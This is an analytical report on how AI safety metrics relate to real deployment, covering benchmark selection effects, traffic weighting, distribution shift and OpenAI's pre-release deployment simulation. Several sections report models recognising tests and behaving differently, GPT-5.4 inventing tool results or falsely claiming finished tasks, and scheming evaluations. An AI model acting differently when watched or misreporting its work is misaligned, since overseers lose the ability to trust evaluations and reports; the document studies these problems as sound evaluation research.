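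| | Harmful share (h) | Rate on harmful requests (a) | Violating responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 70 |
| Twice as many harmful requests | 2% | 5% | 120 |
| Better model | 1% | 2.5% | 45 |
| Better model and twice as many harmful requests | 2% | 2.5% | 70 |
| Model that never violates on harmful requests | 1% | 0% | 20 |

In the second row, the model is unchanged, and a test made up of harmful prompts would still give a rate of 5%. In the fourth row, the model fails half as often on harmful requests, but the harmful-output rate over all the company's traffic would not improve.

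Benign requests account for more than a quarter of the violations at the starting point, even though each is 250 times less likely to cause a violation than a harmful request. They are easy to leave out because b is hard to measure. At a rate of 0.02%, a test with 10,000 benign prompts would produce about two failures. If b were really 0.05%, the total would be about 100 violations per 100,000 requests instead of 70.

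### Two rates for the same models

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for several of its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., OpenAI, June 2026) compares failures on Challenging Prompts with failures in ChatGPT's deployment traffic. The traffic samples contain about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All three are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Each cell below gives the rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in that order.

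| Hazard category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% → 6.7% | 53.0 → 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% → 21.0% | 70.4 → 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% → 5.7% | 38.0 → 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% → 2.1% → 2.9% | 19.7 → 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% → 7.7% → 0.0% | 23.6 → 13.2 → 11.4 |
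| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.3 → 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% → 3.4% | 9.4 → 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.5 → 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.0 → 0.8 → 4.6 |

The rates on Challenging Prompts are often hundreds of times higher than in deployment, as expected for a test built from earlier failures. They also poorly predict which categories cause the most violations in deployment. GPT-5.2 failed more than twice as often on graphic violence as on sexual content in the test, but only about an eighth as often in deployment. The test and deployment rates moved in the same direction in 16 of 27 comparisons between successive models, including the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

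The mismatch between the two rates is most striking for sexual content. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on Challenging Prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while failures in deployment rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. A change in users could explain this. If GPT-5.2 improved as much on real requests for sexual content as it did on the test, those requests would have had to become about 2.8 times as common. GPT-5.2 also had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 (37.8 against 56.2) when Williams and colleagues had the models answer earlier real conversations again, which is some evidence for this explanation. But those reruns did not fully reproduce the conditions inside ChatGPT, so the rise may have come from the product's settings instead.

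The model could also have become more permissive in ways that the test did not cover. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 Instant, a faster counterpart to the Thinking model, generally refused fewer requests for sexualised text. The deployment figures cover only the Thinking models, so this is at most weak evidence.

### Chance, revised scores and selection

The rise in the violation rate in deployment is too large to be due to chance. If each conversation contributed one graded response, the two rates correspond to about 106 and 177 violations, and the difference between them is more than four times its standard error. The rates for rarer categories are much less certain. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 for extremism corresponds to only one or two responses.

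The measurements are less stable than those standard errors suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published three months before the paper, implies a rate of 59.5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 on sexual content, while the paper reports 88.7. For harassment, the two rates are nearly equal (55.9 and 56.0). OpenAI warned in the card that its traffic and its methods of processing and grading drift over time. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during those periods.

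OpenAI has also revised the Challenging Prompts scores. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, puts the failure rate on sexual content at 6.7% for GPT-5.1 and 6.0% for GPT-5.2, which is almost no improvement. The two rates still support different conclusions about GPT-5.2, but the evidence that they moved in opposite directions is weaker than the paper's table suggests.

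The revision matters even more for non-violent wrongdoing, which covers illegal conduct such as fraud. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test, and in its March card OpenAI described the improvement over GPT-5.2 as statistically significant. The April card lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate from 7.7% to 0.7%, which removed most of that improvement. In deployment the rate went from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

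GPT-5.4's rate of 11.4 per 100,000 represents about 80 responses, and a conditional rate of exactly 0% could not produce them at any traffic share. The model's true failure rate on prompts like those in the test may be slightly above zero, since a model that fails on 0.5% of such prompts would still get a perfect score on 300 of them about a fifth of the time. Some of the 80 may also be false alarms, because a grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in 10,000 adds about 10 per 100,000. Or the failures may come from requests unlike those in the test.

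The last explanation is likely to be part of the answer because of how OpenAI selects Challenging Prompts. Suppose a tester collects real prompts on which an old model failed. For any one prompt, let p_old and p_new be the old and new models' elicitation probabilities. The new model's expected rate on the collected prompts is

E[p_old × p_new] / E[p_old]

where E is the average over all traffic. Each prompt therefore counts in proportion to the old model's chance of failing on it. If the old model was reliable on some kind of request, that kind hardly appears in the test, and a new model can get much worse at it without losing any marks.

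The rate per harmful request and the rate over all traffic can differ widely. In an invented example, one prompt in 1,000 is a known weak spot, and the users' requests never change.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on weak spots | 30% | 10% |
| Failure rate on everything else | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Rate on the collected prompts | 18% | 6% |
| Rate over all traffic, per 100,000 | 50 | 70 |

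The new model's violation rate on the test is a third of the old model's, but its users see 40% more violations. Selection alone can therefore produce the pattern in the sexual-content figures, even if users ask for the same things.

Selection can also concentrate a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged the old model's reply to a certain kind of prompt, that prompt may end up in the test, where the grader is likely to make the same mistake about the next model. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail on 13.2% of the hate prompts, but OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, and translating it does not break OpenAI's policy.

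### Estimating exposure from a benchmark

Researchers without access to deployment traffic can still estimate exposure by weighting benchmark results by real use, as Yu and colleagues recommend. Their formula for each hazard category is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence here is the share of WildChat requests in the category. The table below adds two categories to the published Claude 3 Haiku example, and its last column shows the formula's result for the published numbers.

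| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

Two of the published results do not follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, 19.4% of 0.79% is about 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 150 per 100,000 requests. For sexual content, 15.2% of 5.93% is about 9.0 × 10⁻³, or 900 per 100,000. The two refusal rates may have been swapped in the main table, since the appendix lists them the other way round, with 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism. If the appendix is right, the frequencies are 1.15 × 10⁻² for sexual content and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for violence and extremism, and the main table has swapped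 the results as well.

The error reverses the conclusion about these two categories. The published estimate for violence and extremism is about ten times the estimate for sexual content, but with either correction, the estimate for sexual content is six to ten times higher. The broader argument still holds, because categories with similar refusal rates differ greatly in how often users would get an answer.

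Yu and colleagues say that the calibration preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but not for a total over several categories. In the appendix's figures, if the four categories count equally, Claude 3 Opus fails to refuse 14.9% of requests and Llama 3 8B 17.1%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, the totals are about 2,000 per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama, so Llama looks safer. The ranking reverses because sexual content makes up more than 90% of Opus's total, and Opus refuses less of it than Llama does.

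The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category, but real requests may be much milder. WildChat's users are also an unusual group, since they got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this sampling bias and present the calculation as an illustration of how much prevalence matters, not as a precise estimate.

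A more basic problem is that an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. A good reply to someone who mentions suicide may express concern and give the number of a crisis line. OpenAI now claims that GPT-6 Astra is better at "safely completing unsafe requests", which a refusal rate would count as a failure. The formula therefore needs a third factor, the share of non-refusals that violate the policy:

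frequency of violations = prevalence × (1 − refusal rate) × share of answers that violate

If one in ten of Claude 3 Haiku's answers about sexual content broke the policy, the recalculated rate of 900 per 100,000 would fall to 90. The formula would still leave out violating responses to benign requests.

### How often a topic comes up and how often the reply is bad

Readers can easily mistake prevalence for a failure rate, especially when a company publishes only one of the two. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it also published figures on sensitive conversations. The first column of figures below covers users' messages, and the other two cover the model's replies.

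| Area | Messages with possible signs | Reduction in inadequate replies in deployment | Failures on difficult test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.01% (psychosis or mania only) | 65% | 73% → 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 3% |

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure includes these users whether or not ChatGPT gave them a dangerous reply. It could rise because more people in distress were seeking help, which might be a welcome change if the replies were good.

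OpenAI reported relative reductions in inadequate replies but did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, nobody can calculate how many users received an inadequate reply before or after the update. That number also depends on how many messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If those messages had doubled over the same period, a 65% lower rate per message would have meant only 30% fewer inadequate replies.

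The failure rates on the difficult conversations cannot fill the gap, because the tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), like Challenging Prompts, are built around earlier failures. Improvement on these tests can also be misleading. Failures fell by 89% on the mental-health test, compared with 65% in deployment, and by 94% on the emotional-reliance test, compared with about 80% in deployment. Selecting prompts that the old model failed on tends to produce this pattern. On the suicide and self-harm test, however, failures fell by 61%, slightly less than the 65% in deployment.

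Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found smaller improvements, between 39% and 52%. The baseline was GPT-4o rather than the previous version of GPT-5, so these figures measure a different change. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

These figures cannot validly be combined with the later ones from deployment. Williams and colleagues report 5.6 self-harm violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 Thinking, and 0.05% of messages is 50 per 100,000. Dividing the first rate by the second would suggest that about one reply in nine was bad, but the violations come from the Thinking model alone, while the 50 per 100,000 covers ChatGPT as a whole. The two figures also rely on different definitions.

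### Which model answers, and what gets blocked

Even within ChatGPT, different models receive different requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking, which it believes apply safety guidelines more consistently. This is probably good for users, but it makes the reasoning models look worse when their harmful-output rate is measured over all traffic.

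Suppose a default model violates the policy on 6% of harmful requests and 0.02% of benign ones, while a reasoning model does so half as often, on 3% and 0.01%. If 0.5% of the requests routed to the default model are harmful, compared with 4% of those routed to the reasoning model, their violation rates over all traffic are about 50 and 130 per 100,000 requests. Someone who compared only those rates would wrongly conclude that OpenAI was sending vulnerable people to the more dangerous model.

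Users can cause the same effect by switching to whichever model is more likely to grant a request, which would give the more permissive model a larger share of harmful requests. Conditional rates from real traffic can also be skewed, because the self-harm conversations that reach the reasoning model may be more serious than those that stay with the default one. To compare the models fairly, a developer can apply both models' conditional rates to the same traffic shares, much as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age, or have both models answer the same sample of conversations.

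Filters also change both rates. Suppose a filter in the first example blocks 80% of violating responses to harmful requests, but only 20% of those to benign requests, which have fewer warning signs. Users would then see about 26 violations per 100,000 requests instead of 70, and around 60% of them would come from benign requests. The conditional rate for harmful requests would fall from 5% to 1%, even though the model would be the same. The filter might also change the traffic, since some people reword a blocked request and others give up.

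In its cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates each model's violations without these other safeguards and expects users to experience lower rates. An unconditional rate can also leave out part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats (which are not saved in a user's history), conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Misuse could be more or less common in any of these.

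### When each rate is the right one

The rate per harmful request does not depend on how often users make such requests, so developers need it to find out whether their safety training worked. It is also more useful than the rate over all traffic to an outsider who wants to know what happens when someone asks the model for help with a crime.

An unconditional rate measures exposure, and multiplying it by the volume of traffic gives an estimated number of violations. Yu and colleagues do this for copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts that used human-written jailbreaks, and about 1% of WildChat messages contained well-known jailbreak patterns. Multiplying these rates gives 6 failures per 100,000 messages, or about 220 a year on a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages. Assuming that about 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, with typical damages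 of about $31,600, they estimate a cost of roughly $10,000 a year. The estimate is rough, partly because most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, but it could not be made from the 0.6% alone.

Which rate matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi says he does not much mind if determined users can get a model to produce hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice. He also welcomes OpenAI's greater attention to deployment traffic. His view is reasonable for hate, where the damage depends largely on how many people see it, but not for nerve agent instructions, where one successful request could be enough to cause serious harm.

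OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section for each kind of rate, one on Challenging Prompts and one on forecasts of how often violations will occur in deployment. If OpenAI also published the share of traffic in each category, readers could see whether a change in the rate over all traffic came from the model or from its users.

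## How benchmark prompts differ from real use

Weighting a benchmark by traffic shares corrects for how often people ask about each topic. But it assumes that the benchmark's prompts on a topic resemble what users write about it and that the model responds to both in the same way, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Where the prompts differ

Benchmarks often give every topic equal weight. In AILuminate, sexual content and self-harm count equally, but in the WildChat figures that Yu and colleagues use, requests for sexual content are about 120 times as common.

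Benchmark prompts also tend to state a harmful purpose openly, which makes the right response easy to define. Real users may be vague, or may receive a harmful response without asking for anything harmful. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in about 32 of every 100,000 responses in deployment, nearly nine times its rate of unsafe replies about self-harm.

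Most benchmark prompts are single messages. In real use, a message may follow twenty others in which the user has described an illness or set up a story. The question "How much would it take?" is harmless after a discussion of paint but alarming after one about overdoses.

A benchmark in one language can miss failures in another. Gemma 7B, for example, fulfilled few of SORRY-Bench's requests in English but most of them in Tamil.

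Companies usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. A test without them measures a different system from the one people use, as Llama 2's results on XSTest showed. OpenAI also changed its system prompts while the GPT-5 models were in use, so a test that copies the product's instructions can soon be out of date.

Chatbots now search the web, run code and read attached files. Williams and colleagues note that one programming task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A text-only test is unlikely to reveal failures that involve tools. In deployment, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 207 of every 100,000 responses, nearly twice its rate of disallowed sexual content.

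Real use also changes after a benchmark is fixed. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, one developer describes a recent wave of bad online advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Another describes trying to catch up with online communities that find new ways around safeguards. Three of the developers expected the meaning of "harmful" to change over time and between settings. Such changes can make old labels wrong even for prompts that people still send.

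### Measuring the distance

In July 2026, Kaur measured how much two public benchmarks differ from ordinary use. She compared the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench with 9,089 user queries drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Her method turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, in two ways. One, called TF-IDF, counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to those that few texts contain. The other uses a small neural network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual similarity score for two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

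similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

| Method | Benchmark prompts with one another | Benchmark prompts with user queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Neural network | 0.19 | 0.055 |

By either method, benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as much as they resemble user queries. This mainly shows that the benchmarks are narrow. Texts on any single subject, such as cake recipes, would resemble one another more than they resembled general conversation. Kaur does not report how similar user queries are to one another, which would be a useful baseline. If that figure is also about 0.055, benchmark prompts are as similar to user queries as user queries are to one another.

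Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Passing both benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model would do well on user queries.

These scores leave out much of what matters for safety. They cover only the first message of each conversation, so they miss differences in conversation length, system prompts and files. Requests with similar wording can also carry very different risks, such as asking how to kill a Python process and asking how to kill a person.

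The largest limitation is that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while deployment traffic also includes deliberate attacks. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could resemble those attacks, as its designers intend, even if it differs greatly from ordinary queries. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so this is hard to check. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

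### What a zero on the test implies

Suppose a model never violates the policy in English and always does in Tamil. An English test gives a rate of 0%, however many prompts it contains. The deployment rate is 2% if 2% of traffic is in Tamil, and 100% if all of it is.

Kaur gives the general argument. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts, P the distribution of prompts in deployment, and h(x) the chance of a harmful response to prompt x. The test estimates the average of h over Q, while users experience the average over P. h could be close to 1 on a set of prompts that has almost no weight in Q and almost all the weight in P, and 0 on all other prompts. The test rate would then be close to 0 and the deployment rate close to 1. Collecting more prompts from Q improves the estimate of the average over Q, but it puts no upper limit on the average over P.

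A milder version of this example has occurred. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing but still broke the policy on such wrongdoing in deployment.

To get from the test rate to a limit on the deployment rate, a tester has to assume something about how P and Q are related. Sort the prompts into kinds, and suppose the model fails on real prompts of each tested kind no more often than on the test's prompts of that kind. Let c be the largest ratio between a tested kind's share of traffic and its share of the test, and let u be the share of traffic that belongs to kinds the test leaves out. Then

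deployment rate ≤ c × test rate + u

The test rate here is the true rate over Q, not the observed one. With c = 3, a test rate of 0.1% and u = 5%, the deployment rate is at most 5.3%, and nearly all of that comes from the untested traffic. If a benchmark contains only harmful requests, u could be 99%, and the limit is then useless unless the tester separately measures failures on benign requests.

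Each part of this link can be checked.

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The test covers nearly everything users ask for (u is small) | Sort a random sample of real conversations into kinds and count those missing from the test |
| No tested kind is much more common in traffic than in the test (c is small) | Compare the shares in the same sample, and repeat as traffic changes |
| Real prompts are no harder than test prompts of the same kind | Run the model on real prompts of that kind and grade the responses in the same way |
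| The model behaves the same way in a test as in use | Send the same requests with and without signs of a test |

The third assumption can fail even though testers often choose prompts for their difficulty, because prompts chosen with an earlier model can miss a new model's weaknesses. Most of these checks also need recent traffic, which usually only the developer has. Deployment simulation avoids some of the problem by using recent real conversations as the test.

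### Tests that a model can recognise

The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use fails if the model recognises a test and acts differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each transcript came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of conversations from real use.

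The copies relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations they mislabelled seemed to come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

These tests covered scheming (the covert pursuit of unwanted aims), cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and question answering. None was a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so the figures don't show how recognisable HarmBench and Challenging Prompts are. Challenging Prompts may be harder to recognise because real users wrote the prompts.

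A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about being tested. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the detector labelled 99.93% of transcripts as evaluations, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never showed awareness of an alignment evaluation. Its reasoning showed such awareness in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of the cheating tests and 0.018% of production conversations.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from deployment data. It also found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it lists evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its work.

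### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Williams and colleagues had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate, from 0 to 4, how much awareness of being tested influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in production. Much of that gap exists because GPT-5.2 rarely reasons about being tested in production. The ratings are also the monitor's interpretation of the reasoning, not an experimental result.

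*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the signs of a test in 200 HarmBench prompts while keeping the requests the same. On average, the 35 open models tested complied with 18.0% of the original requests. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better in tests, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. The models may have become more cautious whenever a sentence raised the stakes, so the result doesn't show that they are safer in tests than in use.

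Nayan and colleagues also found that some models detected the format of a test rather than its purpose. A score of 0.5 on their detection measure is no better than guessing. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 when evaluation and deployment prompts each came in both benchmark and casual formats.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model's harmful-output rate look too high. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts called FORTRESS. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning treated the prompt as a capability test than when it treated the prompt as a safety test. A model may answer a harmful request that it treats as an exam question because exams give credit for answers.

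Other experiments directly suppress a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is some of the most worrying evidence because it comes from a commercial model, but weakening those features could have affected the model's behaviour in other ways.

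Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that changing neurons associated with mentions of a test also directly reduced refusals in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They fixed the activity of up to 30,000 of these neurons. Refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model never mentioned a test with or without the change, compared with 54.5% when they fixed random neurons. Removing mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the overall fall in refusals. About half came from the direct effect on refusal, and unspoken awareness could account for at most 39% to 47%. Attributing the whole fall to awareness would therefore greatly overstate its effect on this model.

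Evaluation awareness may also make successive models harder to compare. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that mentions of a test roughly doubled between two versions of OLMo, an open model, whose only difference was about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). If models refuse more often when they mention a test, the later version could get a lower harmful-output rate on a benchmark without being safer in use.

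The evidence that models recognize tests is much stronger than the evidence about how this recognition affects harmful-output rates. The effect varies between models and can be an increase or a decrease, so testers can't apply a standard correction. They need to measure the effect for each model by comparing its responses to prompts that differ only in their signs of a test.

### Tests that are meant to be unrepresentative

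A defender of benchmarks can reply that a stress test should not resemble ordinary use. If one request in 100,000 concerns weapons, a random sample of 10,000 requests will contain none about 90% of the time. Collecting 500 weapons requests would take a sample of about 50 million. Williams and colleagues accept this argument and say that traditional tests remain crucial for rare, severe risks.

The reply is right that a failure shows a model can produce harmful output, such as usable instructions for a nerve agent, however unusual the prompt was. It also justifies comparing how well two models resist a given set of attacks, provided that the test treats both fairly. A developer can use the same attacks to check whether new safety training has fixed a known weakness.

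A low score on a stress test does not by itself show that the rate in deployment is low. The test may not represent real attackers either, since they may use other methods and keep trying after a refusal. To estimate how often they would succeed, a tester has to show how the test's attacks relate to the ones they use.

Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on a good score than on a bad one. If a model refuses because it recognises a stress test, the test will miss failures that a real attacker could cause. A harmful response is still a failure even if the model recognised the test.

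## Predicting the deployment rate before release

A developer can measure its model's harmful-output rate on real traffic after release, but by then users have received the violating responses. Deployment simulation forecasts that rate before release. The developer takes recent conversations with its current model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how many of the new replies break the policy. OpenAI has tested the method on its own models, with mixed results.

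### The procedure

Williams and colleagues simulate a deployment as follows:

1. **Sample recent conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. If that is the fourth of six messages, the old model's fourth reply and everything after it are dropped.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The unreleased model answers the chosen message under conditions as close as possible to those in the product.
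3. **Search for new failures.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer doesn't yet track.
4. **Freeze the graders.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grading instructions for every category.
5. **Forecast the rates.** The share of new replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
6. **Measure again after release.** The same graders label real traffic, and the developer compares the two rates.

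In the notation R(M; D, J), let X be the unreleased model and Y the current one. The developer wants to know R(X; D_X, J), the new model's rate on its own future traffic, and estimates it with R(X; D_Y, J), its rate on the current model's traffic. Both use the same grader J. If J flags twice as many responses as it should before and after release, the forecast can match the later measurement perfectly while both are double the true rate. A successful forecast therefore shows that OpenAI can predict its own later measurement, but the accuracy of that measurement depends on its graders.

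The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve noticeably. Using real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests, since GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as evaluations about as often as it did real ones.

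### How OpenAI tested it

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four Thinking models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from OpenAI's employees, Codex (its coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models, as well as the business accounts and other traffic mentioned earlier. The results may not apply to any of the excluded traffic.

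The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real rates already existed. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts and statistical tests for 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for the deception categories it also read the reasoning trace.

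The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before they first looked at the real rates. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but a developer would need such forecasts before release.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumed that each category's rate would match the previous model's. The other converted scores on Challenging Prompts into deployment rates, using a line fitted to the three earlier models, and covered only nine categories of disallowed content.

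### Whether a rate will rise or fall

Those nine categories and three successive releases gave 27 changes to predict. The simulation did much better than Challenging Prompts when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but not when the change was smaller.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
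| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, so the test could only predict no change. The simulation missed one large change, the rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, which Challenging Prompts also missed. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the release for which the forecasts were blind. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

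The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes the study's 20 categories and then reports that the simulation had a 92% success rate (12 of 13). That rate covers only the nine categories that both methods could predict. For large changes in all tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

A developer can't use the 1.5 threshold before release, because it depends on how much the real rate later changes. The developer does know the size of the forecast change. According to the rates Williams and colleagues list for the nine categories, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases. It had the direction right in 10 of them, and the real change was that large in 7. These forecasts are still useful warnings, though less reliable than the figure of 12 out of 13 suggests.

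Small changes also matter when a category is common. The simulation correctly predicted every large change for GPT-5.4, but it also predicted that the total of the nine category rates would fall by 6% from GPT-5.2, and the actual total rose by 22%. (A response can count in more than one category, so this total is not exactly the share of responses that violate the policy.) Sexual content and harassment made up over 60% of GPT-5.4's total, and both rose modestly when the simulation had predicted small falls.

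### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The paper reports a median error of that size. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

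Assuming no change does about as well as the simulation on median error and correlation. For the 20 rates listed for GPT-5.4, both methods have a median error of about 1.5, and the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. Some categories are about a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will have a high correlation.

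The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
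| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered tests used a score that measures how surprising the real count is, given the forecast. If the grader flags K of N responses and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The researchers averaged the difference between two methods' scores across the categories. They calculated how often an average at least this favourable to the simulation would arise if each category's difference were equally likely to favour either method. That frequency is the p-value, and a small one is evidence that the simulation is better.

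| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

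No version provided good evidence for the study's main hypothesis, that the simulation beats the assumption of no change. OpenAI doesn't mention in its summary of the research that the test failed. The result depends heavily on a few common categories. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for that category is less precise. But leaving out a category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of registering the test.

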